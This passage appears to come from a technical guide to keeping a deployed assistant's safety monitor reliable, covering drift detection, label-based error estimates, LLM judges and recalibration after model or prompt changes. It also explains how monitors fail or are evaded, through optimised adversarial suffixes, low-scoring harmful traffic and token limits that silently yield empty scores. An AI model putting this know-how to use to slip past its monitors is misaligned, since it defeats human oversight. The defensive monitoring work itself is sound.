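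Comparing the monitor with a second one that the attacker didn't target can catch such cases. In a larger set of 49 harmful prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack, Llama Guard's score was far enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm on 37. Random suffixes of the same length raised an alarm on only 6 of 49. In a separate test, the attack was optimised against two versions of DeBERTa at once and got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged. The comparison also gives no warning if both monitors miss the same inputs, as Karne's text guards often did.

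Another way is to examine the text itself. One of Zhou and colleagues' detectors has an LLM propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed, then bets on the answers in later examples. In a stream of restaurant reviews where the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the detector soon converged on the question of whether a review mentioned ambiance. It detected the change faster than any other method except one that was given the shift in advance. Unlike a KS statistic, a question like this gives the operator somewhere to start looking. On the scribe data, however, the detector was slower than one based on embeddings (numerical summaries of text), because the update had changed the notes in many ways at once.

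Neither method can show whether the correct verdicts have changed. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) splits the evidence from a martingale into two parts, one for a change in how common each class is, such as a flu epidemic, and one for a change in what each class looks like, such as a new flu strain with different symptoms. Both parts require the correct label for every case.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

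Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence instead of labels. The simplest, average confidence, takes the mean of the probabilities a classifier gives that its verdicts are right. For three verdicts with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the expected number of correct ones is 2.4, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if the confidences are calibrated on live traffic, meaning that they match how often the verdicts are right there. They also calculate a margin of error from the individual confidences.

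Kivimäki and colleagues tested average confidence on simulated data in which true accuracy fell gradually from 89.7% to 83.8%. In batches of 100 and 500 predictions, it followed the decline without bias. A rival method, average thresholded confidence, sets a threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the known error rate, then estimates accuracy as the share of live cases above it. This method increasingly underestimated accuracy as the shift grew. But the researchers had generated the right and wrong verdicts from the confidences, so the assumption behind average confidence held by design. In further experiments where the inputs shifted, the best method varied from case to case, and in many cases estimation error rose with calibration error.

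Calibration is easy to check on the reference data, but checking it on live data requires the labels that the method is meant to replace. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about how the data have shifted, no method can estimate accuracy correctly in every case. For example, two weeks of traffic could have identical texts and scores, except that in the second week a common word has become slang for a drug. Any method that uses only the texts and scores gives the same accuracy estimate for both weeks, and that estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

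The estimates are most useful where mistakes are common, as with LLM judges that are wrong about a fifth of the time. For the assistant's monitor, overall accuracy is nearly meaningless, since a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. The operator would want to know how many harmful conversations score below 0.83, and could estimate this by converting the scores into calibrated probabilities and adding them up over the unflagged conversations. With 99,000 unflagged conversations and an average probability of 0.00004, the estimate is four missed conversations a day. If the probabilities are too high by 0.001 on average, the estimate becomes 103. To confirm with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged conversations are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find none harmful.

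## Estimating live error rates from a few labels

In most systems, reviewers read only the conversations that the monitor flags. They learn how many flags were wrong but never see the harmful conversations it missed, so a monitor that catches all the harmful conversations can look the same to them as one that catches a tenth of them.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors usually verify a diagnosis only in patients who test positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsied patient represents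 10 patients if the scan was normal and only 1.33 if it was abnormal. With these weights, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

### Weighting each label

A monitor's operator can make the same correction by having reviewers label a random sample of unflagged conversations and weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose harm has risen far above the assistant's usual ten conversations a day. The monitor flags 1,250 of the day's 100,000 conversations, and reviewers find that 250 of those are harmful. They also read a random 500 of the 98,750 unflagged conversations and find two harmful ones. Each unflagged conversation had a 500 in 98,750 chance of selection, so each harmful one in the sample counts as 197.5. The monitor therefore missed an estimated 395 harmful conversations and caught 250 of an estimated 645, a detection rate of about 39%.

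With only two cases, the exact 95% interval for the number of misses runs from about 50 to 1,400, so the detection rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 84%. The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors would put the upper limit near 950 misses and the lower limit below zero.

A single label can also change the estimate a lot. If reviewers had found one harmful conversation instead of two, the estimated detection rate would have been 56%. If they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%. One missed case among the patients examined would have reduced it to 70%.

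More labels help if the rate is stable. After 30 such days, reviewers would have read 15,000 unflagged conversations and found about 60 harmful ones, which narrows the range for the detection rate to about 33–45%. On the assistant's ordinary days, when the monitor misses about four harmful conversations, reviewers would probably find one miss or none even after reading 15,000 conversations. A random audit can therefore show that misses have become common, but the operator still needs collected and staged examples to measure the detection rate while harm is very rare.

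### Reading more of the suspicious conversations

As with reference data, reviewers can read some kinds of unflagged conversation at a higher rate if the operator knows each one's chance of selection. Pinterest uses this to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection is proportional to

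(number of views) × (risk score + a small constant).

The constant gives even items with a score near zero some chance of selection. The estimate then divides each item's label by its chance of selection, so the risk score affects the estimate's precision but not what it measures.

For the assistant, suppose 3,750 of the unflagged conversations score between 0.5 and 0.83 and contain 300 of the 395 misses. The other 95,000 contain the remaining 95. If reviewers read 100 conversations from the upper group and 400 from the lower, the standard error of the estimate is about 180 misses, compared with about 280 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need almost 1,200 conversations to match that precision. The estimate still depends heavily on rare finds, because each harmful conversation found in the lower group adds about 238 misses to it.

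An attacker who gets low scores for harmful conversations moves them into the group that reviewers read least. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which uses the same kind of weighting to study toxic comments, shows that this can't bias the estimate. Even automatic scores chosen to mislead, with full knowledge of the right answers, could only increase the number of human labels needed. This holds only if the weights are right, so the system should record each conversation's chance of selection when it draws the sample.

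Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, describe another Pinterest system that keeps such records. A model scores borderline content, passes low-scoring items without review and sends the rest to staff, who also audit some of the passed items. If *q* is the chance that staff label an item, the miss rate is

(sum of 1/*q* over low-quality items found among those passed) / (sum of 1/*q* over all low-quality items found).

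By this estimate, the model passed 13.18% of low-quality items, while 42% of the items it scored went through without review. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights so that single items can't dominate the estimate. The largest weights belong to passed items that had a small chance of an audit, so capping them tends to make the estimated miss rate too low.

### When reviewers disagree

The audit so far assumes that reviewers are always right. When harm is rare, the most damaging mistake is to call a harmless conversation harmful. Let θ be the true share of harmful conversations, *r* the share of them that reviewers recognise, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that reviewers wrongly call harmful. The share they record is

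*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues point out that if θ and *f* are both 0.1%, about half of all recorded violations are mistakes. Missing a tenth of the real violations would lower the recorded share by only a tenth.

In the assistant's audit, an *f* of 0.2% would produce one mistaken label in 500 on average, so one of the two apparent misses could easily be harmless. If the operator knows *r* and *f*, solving the formula for θ gives

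θ = (recorded share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With a recorded share of 0.4%, an *f* of 0.2% and an *r* of 90%, θ is about 0.22%, which means 220 misses instead of 395. But measuring an *f* as low as 0.2% takes thousands of labels, and the corrected estimate is only as accurate as that measurement.

It takes less work to have two more people read every unflagged conversation that the first reviewer calls harmful, since there are only a few each day. They should also read some that the first reviewer cleared, to estimate how much harm reviewers overlook. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for *f*, because two reviewers who agree on 93% of a test set in which harm is common could still disagree about far more than 0.2% of ordinary conversations.

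Pinterest uses an LLM as its daily labeller and checks its labels against the majority vote of three people before relying on a new measurement. If the estimate jumps, the system labels the same sample again and sends the violations that most affect the result to experts. Dobi and colleagues report that the LLM's false positives are mostly borderline cases and rarely innocuous content. Experts use the borderline cases to tighten the written instructions. A change in instructions can look like a change in harm, so the operator should ask reviewers to relabel some old conversations under the new instructions before comparing months.

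### Testing for a rise in the error rate

An operator who computes a new 95% interval every week, and raises an alarm when it lies above a limit, will eventually get a false alarm, just as with repeated tests on unlabelled scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with two confidence bounds. They use "risk" to mean the average of any loss with a known maximum, such as the share of wrong verdicts. The test has four steps:

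1. From labelled reference data, compute an upper bound *U* on the reference risk.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase that doesn't matter in practice.
3. After each new live label, compute a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average live risk so far. This has to be an anytime-valid bound, one that is unlikely ever to be wrong however often the operator recomputes it.
4. Raise an alarm if *L*ₜ > *U* + tolerance.

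If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. If *U* has a 5% chance of being wrong and *L*ₜ has a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. The live labels must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

For the assistant, the risk could be the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations during the reference phase and found none harmful, *U* is 0.1%. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower bound on the live share passes 0.2%. If the live share rises to 0.4%, as in the audit above, an ordinary bound computed only once would typically need more than 2,000 labels to pass 0.2%, which takes over four days at 500 labels a day. An anytime-valid bound needs more labels than that.

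Using labels to track the error rate avoids the false alarms that harmless changes can set off in a test on unlabelled scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images with motion blur, with zigzag lines drawn over them, or with the digit moved to one side. They allowed the error rate to rise by ten percentage points. Only the images with moved digits consistently raised an alarm, although to a person this change looks the mildest of the three.

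Averaging over the whole live phase makes the test slow to notice late changes. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of its first 9,000 labelled verdicts and on 30% of those that follow, and the limit is 15%. The running average doesn't reach 15% until 3,000 labels after the change, and a test that allows for chance takes longer still. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) avoids this by computing its bound only from labels drawn at random within a recent window, but a window holds fewer labels, so the bound is less precise.

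### Betting that the limit has been broken

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of its running average. They bet against the claim that the risk is at most ε, much as the tests on unlabelled scores bet against the reference distribution. Wealth starts at 1, and each labelled output with loss *z*ₜ between 0 and 1 changes it to

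*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(*z*ₜ − ε)).

The stake λₜ is between 0 and 1/ε and may depend only on earlier labels. The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/δ. If the expected loss, given everything seen so far, never exceeds ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, even if the outputs depend on one another.

With ε and δ both at 10% and a fixed stake of 2, an error multiplies wealth by 2.8 and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.8. Three errors in a row raise wealth from 1 to 22, past the alarm level of 10. At an error rate of 30%, wealth typically takes about 15 labels to grow from 1 to 10.

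Timans and colleagues increase the stake when recent losses are well above ε and set it to zero when they are below ε, which saves wealth during good periods. A late change can still take longer to detect, because evidence from the good period keeps the stake low. Computing the stake from a sliding window shortens the delay but makes the bets more erratic.

They tested the method on satellite images, with a classifier trained on eleven years of data and monitored over the following five as land use changed. The classifier gave each image a set of possible labels, and an error meant that the set left out the right one. The error rate fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply. The betting test detected the rise sooner than the other tests with a false alarm guarantee. Comparing the running average of observed errors with the limit gave earlier alarms, but some came before the true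 error rate had passed the limit.

Timans and colleagues' guarantee covers one monitor threshold at a time. They warn that it needs a further correction if an operator runs a separate test for each of, say, a hundred thresholds and switches to one that hasn't yet set off an alarm.

Betting also works when some outputs are more likely to be labeled than others. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) proves that a related test stays valid if the system requests each label at random, with a known probability no lower than a fixed minimum, and weights the result by the inverse of that probability. The operator can therefore have reviewers read more of the high-scoring conversations and still check the test after every label.

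### Labels that arrive late

All of these tests can use labels that arrive days after the conversation, one at a time or in batches. The delay adds to the time before an alarm. If labels take a week to arrive, a test that needs 2,000 labels and gets 500 a day can't raise an alarm before the eleventh day after the change.

Labels that arrive at different speeds cause a worse problem. Suppose reviewers clear ordinary conversations within a day but send suspicious ones to a specialist, who takes a week. After two days, almost all the labels come from harmless conversations, so the estimated miss rate is close to zero whatever the true rate is. The operator should group labels by the date of the conversation and wait until nearly all of a day's sample is labeled. Conversations still unlabeled then shouldn't be assumed harmless. The operator can compute the estimate twice, once counting them all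 as harmless and once as harmful, to see how much the missing labels could change it.

### An automatic judge that reads everything

Human labels are slow and expensive, while an LLM judge can label thousands of outputs a day with some bias. In prediction-powered monitoring, the judge labels many outputs and people label a few of the same kind, to measure the judge's bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the error rate at each step as

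η × *J*(unlabelled) + *H*(labelled) − η × *J*(labelled),

where *J* is the error rate according to the judge, *H* is the error rate according to people, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge reads thousands of the assistant's unflagged conversations and calls 0.9% of them harmful. Of the 500 that people also read, the judge calls five harmful (1.0%) and people call two harmful (0.4%). With η = 1, the estimate is 0.9% + 0.4% − 1.0%, or 0.3%. The judge overestimates harm in both groups, so its bias cancels out on average. This works however inaccurate the judge is, provided that people label a random sample and the operator chooses η from earlier data only.

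Zhang and colleagues average these estimates over time and use them in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which gives the same kind of guarantee. In their main experiment on language models, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several public benchmarks. From step 200, they added harder questions, which a larger model had also failed. At each step, a human labelled one answer and only the judge labelled another 15. The total chance of a false alarm was at most 25%, which is high for a system whose alarms are expensive.

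The true risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came near step 500 with the judge and near step 530 with human labels alone, so the judge cut the 250-step delay by about 30 steps. It saved about 30 human labels but required about 8,000 judge calls. In a similar test on image classification, the risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. A method that used no live labels raised no alarm.

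Better judges gave earlier alarms in the question-answering test, as did adjusting η to the judge's recent performance:

| Judge | Average step of alarm, η fixed at 1 | Average step of alarm, η adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest judge and η fixed at 1, the alarm came hardly any sooner than with human labels alone.

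A poor judge removes the gain because it adds noise. Suppose people and the judge flag errors equally often, with one human label for every 15 that only the judge supplies. With η = 1, the estimate is less noisy than human labels alone only if the judge's verdicts have a correlation above 0.53 with people's. A smaller η lowers the required correlation. Using the judge also lets the estimate fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η, instead of between 0 and 1. The test has to allow for this wider range, which makes the lower bound looser. Zhang and colleagues show that the judge speeds up the alarm only if it reduces the noise enough to make up for the looser bound. If it doesn't, the false alarm guarantee still holds, but the operator would do better to ignore the judge.

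*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, simulates the method on a chatbot that invents facts in 28% of conversations, where the limit is 30%. Each week, a judge labels 100 conversations and people label 20 of them. Over 50 weeks in which nothing changed, weekly confidence intervals gave four false alarms and the anytime-valid monitor gave none.

In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15, and the monitor raised its alarm in week 38. This was a long delay, since the true weekly rate had passed 30% in week 18 and reached about 55% by the time of the alarm. Part of the delay came from the running average, which didn't pass 30% until week 25. The tutorial describes the result as some delay in exchange for a more trustworthy alarm, but an operator who needs to act sooner should collect more than 20 human labels a week or use a test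 that gives less weight to old data.

### Auditing only after an alarm

An operator can avoid paying for labels every day by running a label-free test and asking people for labels only when the test raises an alarm. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) built such a system in *Regime-Conditional Verification* around Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels each prompt and response as safe or unsafe. They trained two probes on the classifier's internal activations, using examples labelled under the operator's policy. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict is correct, and the other does the same for "unsafe" verdicts.

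For "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately, the system counts how often the estimated chance of being correct is below 0.5 and below 0.95. It keeps a cumulative sum for each of the four counts and raises a drift alarm when any sum reaches its threshold. More low estimates among "safe" verdicts suggest that the classifier is missing more harm, while more among "unsafe" verdicts suggest more false positives.

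A cumulative sum needs accurate reference rates, but these come from only 2,000 items. If 60 of the 2,000 estimates are below 0.5, the observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2.3% and 3.8%. Sandoval and Topcu therefore drew 400 plausible sets of reference rates and simulated ten harmless streams of 19,000 items for each. They chose alarm levels at which at least 70% of the sets gave no false alarm in any of their ten streams.

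When they monitored average thresholded confidence with a 5% limit on false alarms, an alarm level based on the observed rate alone gave false alarms on 87 of 90 harmless streams. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate cut this to 8. But with the looser 30% limit, both versions gave false alarms on all 90. The share of low-confidence items had risen from 6.1% in the calibration data to 7.3% in the test stream, and the simulations could only allow for chance variation around 6.1%.

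To test detection, Sandoval and Topcu added harmful material from a category the probes had never seen and gradually raised its share of traffic from zero to 30%. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories, at a median share of 11.5%. It also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 harmless streams. For the assistant, 11.5% would be 11,500 conversations a day, and at that false alarm rate the operator would get nearly one false drift alarm a day. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but with no false alarms.

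The probes are more useful after an alarm, when people's labels can improve them. In a separate experiment with 100 simulated changes, an LLM judge stood in for the human reviewers. It labelled 300 recent items to retrain the probes and another 300 to check the result. The system accepted the new probes if, compared with before the change, the detection rate had fallen by no more than five percentage points and the false alarm rate had risen by no more than five. If the probes failed, the system requested another 300 labels, up to four times in all. It accepted new probes in 79 of the 100 cases, usually after the first 300 labels.

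Detection improved in only 44 of the 79 cases counted as repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, so many of the old probes were probably good enough already. The check is also imprecise, since a detection rate measured on those 300 labels has a standard error of 3 to 7 percentage points.

Sandoval and Topcu also introduced several new categories one after another. Two of their five sequences ended with a category that raised no alarm, so the system requested no labels and nobody could tell whether the classifier was missing harm. Operators who rely on such alarms should still have people read a small random sample of unflagged conversations every day.

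## When the model, the prompt or the monitor is changed

A threshold can stop working even if users behave as before. If the operator installs a new version of the assistant or edits its system prompt, the same requests get different answers, which may score higher or lower. If the operator rewrites the monitor's prompt, switches on its reasoning or replaces it with a newer judge model, the same text gets a different score. A new version of the assistant can cause both problems for a probe, because the probe reads the assistant's activations and new weights can change what those activations mean. After such changes, the threshold of 0.83 is based on scores that the live system no longer produces.

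### A new prompt

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a system that accepts a model's answer only if the model's uncertainty about it is below a threshold, and otherwise declines to answer. They had the small model Qwen3-4B answer multiple-choice science questions with the default prompt, and set the threshold so that at most 10% of accepted answers should be wrong. They then tried a prompt in formal academic language and one that asked for explicit reasoning steps.

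| Prompt | Wrong answers, old threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Wrong answers, new threshold | Questions answered, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The formal prompt made almost no difference, while the reasoning prompt raised the error rate to twice the permitted limit. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples brought errors back under the limit, but the system then answered little more than a third of the questions.

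Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning prompt, which they say made the model less certain even about answers it got right. That can't be the whole explanation, because if every answer had only become more uncertain, the old threshold would have accepted fewer answers, with fewer errors among them. The model must also have made more mistakes, or its uncertainty must have predicted them less well.

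### Sampling settings and compressed models

Changing the temperature can change scores even when the model and prompt stay the same. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely next token. Suppose an LLM judge's score is the probability it gives to the answer "harmful" instead of "harmless". Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a score of 0.75, or 3 to 1, becomes 0.90, or 9 to 1. The judge still ranks conversations in the same order, but with a flagging threshold of 0.83, it now flags every conversation that used to score above 0.69.

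*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested such changes on eight small models and four datasets. It combined four temperatures with three levels of quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, for a total of twelve configurations. For each question, the model returned a set of possible answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. The table shows how often the set contained the right answer when the model ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5. The threshold came from the same configuration, from each of the other eleven, or from a cautious rule described below. The figures are averages over the eight models.

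| Dataset | Same configuration | Average of the other eleven | Worst of the other eleven | Most cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 91.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

The worst failures came at low temperatures, but the direction of the error was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B did better with thresholds from the other eleven configurations (94.6% on average) than with its own (90.8%). Those configurations differed in both temperature and quantization, so these averages don't separate the two effects.

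The cautious rule computes a threshold for each configuration and then uses the most cautious one everywhere. For a limit on false alarms, that is the highest threshold. Each configuration's own threshold flags at most 1% of harmless conversations, and raising a threshold can only remove flags, so the highest threshold also flags at most 1% in every configuration. The operator doesn't have to divide the 1% among configurations, and the limit holds for any mixture of them. Pooling the data from all twelve configurations gives a guarantee only on average across them, and on MMLU-Pro the pooled threshold reached just 68.6%.

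The most cautious threshold makes the system less useful because it produces larger answer sets. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the sets averaged 4.0 options with mismatched thresholds, 7.1 with the matching one and 7.5 with the most cautious one. The increase from 7.1 to 7.5 was small because this configuration already needed a cautious threshold on most models. For Gemma-2-2B on DBpedia-14, the sets grew from 3.5 categories to 6.0.

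For the judge in the temperature example, the 1% thresholds would be 0.83 at a temperature of 1 and 0.96 at 0.5. Using 0.96 for both would miss every harmful conversation that scores between 0.83 and 0.96 at a temperature of 1. If the system records the settings behind each score, it can apply the matching threshold and catch those conversations. The cautious rule therefore suits an operator who can't tell which configuration produced a score, and it covers only configurations they have tested.

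### Replies without a score

A tight token limit can disable a monitor without any error message. Reasoning models generate hidden reasoning before their visible answer, and both count towards the limit. Leong asked o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts each, with a limit of 16 tokens. All three used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned only empty replies. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 299 valid scores out of 300 and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

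In an earlier test, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as extremely dangerous, largely because Leong's software scored empty replies as 1.0. An operator would soon notice a monitor that flags everything, but if the software had scored empty replies as 0, the monitor would have let every harmful prompt through.

A token limit that works on harmless reference data can still be too low for harmful conversations. Half of o3's replies contained a score at a limit of 46 tokens for harmless prompts and 117 tokens for harmful ones. At 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve predicts a score for more than 99% of harmless prompts, but o3 scored only about 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts also carried adversarial suffixes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of harm, length and suffix. Raising the limit doesn't always help, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for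 any of ten harmful prompts even with a limit of at least 200 tokens.

The operator should count a missing score as a separate outcome, never as a low score. One sound rule is to rank missing scores above all real ones, in both the reference data and live traffic, and to flag them. The 1% conformal limit then covers flags for missing scores as well as flags for high scores. If 30 of the 10,000 reference conversations have no score, they take 30 of the 99 places above the threshold, so the threshold becomes the 70th-highest real score. If 100 or more have no score, the monitor can't flag them all and stay within 1%, so the operator has to repair it first. Retrying with a higher token limit may recover many scores, but the operator must then retry missing scores in the reference data the same way.

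Missing scores also need their own alarm. If 0.3% of scores are normally missing, the assistant would have about 300 missing scores a day. The standard deviation would be 17 if failures are independent, so 400 in a day would suggest a fault. A second alarm should detect a total failure faster, by going off after ten missing scores in a row. Ten scores take about nine seconds of traffic, and all ten would practically never be missing by chance. The software should also reject impossible values. Two of Leong's stored scores were 5.0 and 1945.0, on a scale from 0 to 1.

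### Changes that nobody announces

Many operators rent their assistant or judge from a supplier, who may change it without notice. In April 2025, a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to replies to identify the configuration behind them. In 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they found that no name was stable enough to identify one system, even if it included a release date.

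The original study behind a widely cited example of silent change in GPT-4 compared versions that were explicitly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) nonetheless reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 without any version change.

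One method detects changes by sending the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages ten requests from before a possible change and ten from after. It measures the gap between the averages, then shuffles the 20 results into two random groups many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

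Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the suppliers they asked confirmed a change. They found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This doesn't necessarily contradict the unstable fingerprints, because a fingerprint can change when the supplier updates its servers even if the output is unaffected, and the field test reported only very large jumps. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace provided the log probabilities that the method needs.

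Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the output text. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its likeliest token, but for some prompts two tokens are practically tied and the reply varies. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie. Their method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five that give more than one reply. On most endpoints this takes fewer than 1,500 requests.
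2. Send each of the five another 50 times to record its usual replies.
3. At each check, send each prompt three times, for 15 requests in all, and compare the replies with the record.

When two tokens are perfectly tied, a prompt gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, so identical replies to one prompt are weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would give three identical replies only about once in 1,000 checks. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A supplier's public log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model. In a separate survey, the method found usable prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed on two endpoints where the supplier hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

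*You've Changed* (2025) instead applies Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to linguistic features of longer outputs. None of these methods can show whether a change affects the monitor. With a judge model rented from a provider, the operator can check this more directly by sending it the same 200 stored conversations every night, with its usual prompt and settings. Since the conversations stay the same, a shift in their scores beyond the usual variation must come from the judge or the software around it, whereas a shift in live scores could also come from changes in what users send.

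### Checking a new version

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when a supplier releases a new model version, the operator should suspend the agent, discard the monitor's old baseline, build a new one and restart the agent only after it passes validation. Suspending an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a day would be disruptive, so it is better to keep the old version running until the new one passes. *Test Before You Deploy* calls such a check a compatibility gate. The gate works only if the supplier lets customers choose when to switch.

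If only the monitor changes, the operator can skip the check and recalibrate immediately. The operator scores the 10,000 stored reference conversations with the new monitor and uses the conformal rule to set a new threshold. As long as the stored data still resemble current traffic, reviewers only need to read the highest-scoring conversations they haven't already judged.

When the assistant model changes, the monitor's false alarm rate needs to be checked on the new version's outputs. The operator can have the new version answer a random 500 of one day's conversations while the old version handles the rest. If the false alarm rate is still 1%, the monitor should flag about five harmless conversations. It would flag eleven or more by chance only about 1% of the time, so the operator should then stop the release and recalibrate. Zero flags would have a probability of only 0.7% and could mean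 that the monitor is receiving empty text. Reviewers need to read only the flagged conversations, because at the usual rate of harmful conversations, only one in twenty samples of this size would contain any.

This check catches large failures but often misses moderate ones:

| True false alarm rate | Average flags in 500 | Chance of 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1% |
| 1.2% | 6 | 4% |
| 2% | 10 | 42% |
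| 3% | 15 | 88% |

With a sample of 500 conversations, a doubled false alarm rate passes the check more often than not. With 5,000, the operator would expect 50 flags and stop at 67, so a doubled rate would almost never pass. A sample of 500 would also contain only two or three conversations about advanced chemistry. Even if all 500 had scores, up to 0.6% of all conversations could still lack one.

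More seriously, a new judge that flags exactly five of the 500 might miss every suffix attack that the old one caught. The operator therefore has to rerun the collected harmful examples, type by type. For a new assistant, that means sending it the harmful requests and scoring the new answers.

Comparing versions request by request also helps. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or escalating. Suppose the old and new judges each flag 100 of the 10,000 reference conversations, but have only 40 of those in common. Both flag rates are 1%, but 120 outcomes differ, so the drift is 1.2%. Reviewers can read those 120 conversations to see which judge was right. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer when the outcome stays the same, so *RADE* pairs it with task-specific scoring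 of correctness. It also recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one, because developers may gradually tune a system to a set that never changes.

### What to store with a threshold

A threshold is valid only for the system that produced its reference scores, so the operator needs a record of that system. Ristea and Mavroudis list the parts of a hosted model that can change behind one name, including its weights, system prompts, retrieval, filters, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. For a monitor's threshold, the record should contain:

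- the exact versions of the assistant and the monitor, with a cryptographic hash of the weights if the operator holds them, or the supplier's full model name and fingerprint if not
- the full text of the assistant's system prompt and the monitor's prompt, and the versions of any tools, retrieval sources and filters
- the temperature, quantization, reasoning setting and token limit of both models, and the length at which the software cuts inputs
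- the version of the code that reads scores, and its rule for missing ones
- the source, dates and size of the reference data, how the operator sampled and filtered them, and the instructions that reviewers followed
- the target rate, the calibration rule, whether the monitor flags scores "above" or "at or above" the threshold, and the results of the release check

The operator should also keep the reference conversations themselves for as long as privacy rules allow. Without them, the operator would have to collect new ones to calibrate a new monitor.

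*Silent Updates* (2026) warns that customers may not receive the model described in compliance documents. A written record can't prevent this, but software can catch changes to the versions and settings it can read. It can attach their current values to every live score and refuse to apply a threshold whose record doesn't match. A developer who cuts the judge's token limit from 500 to 16 to save money would then get an error message instead of a day of empty replies.

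## Correcting thresholds after the traffic has changed

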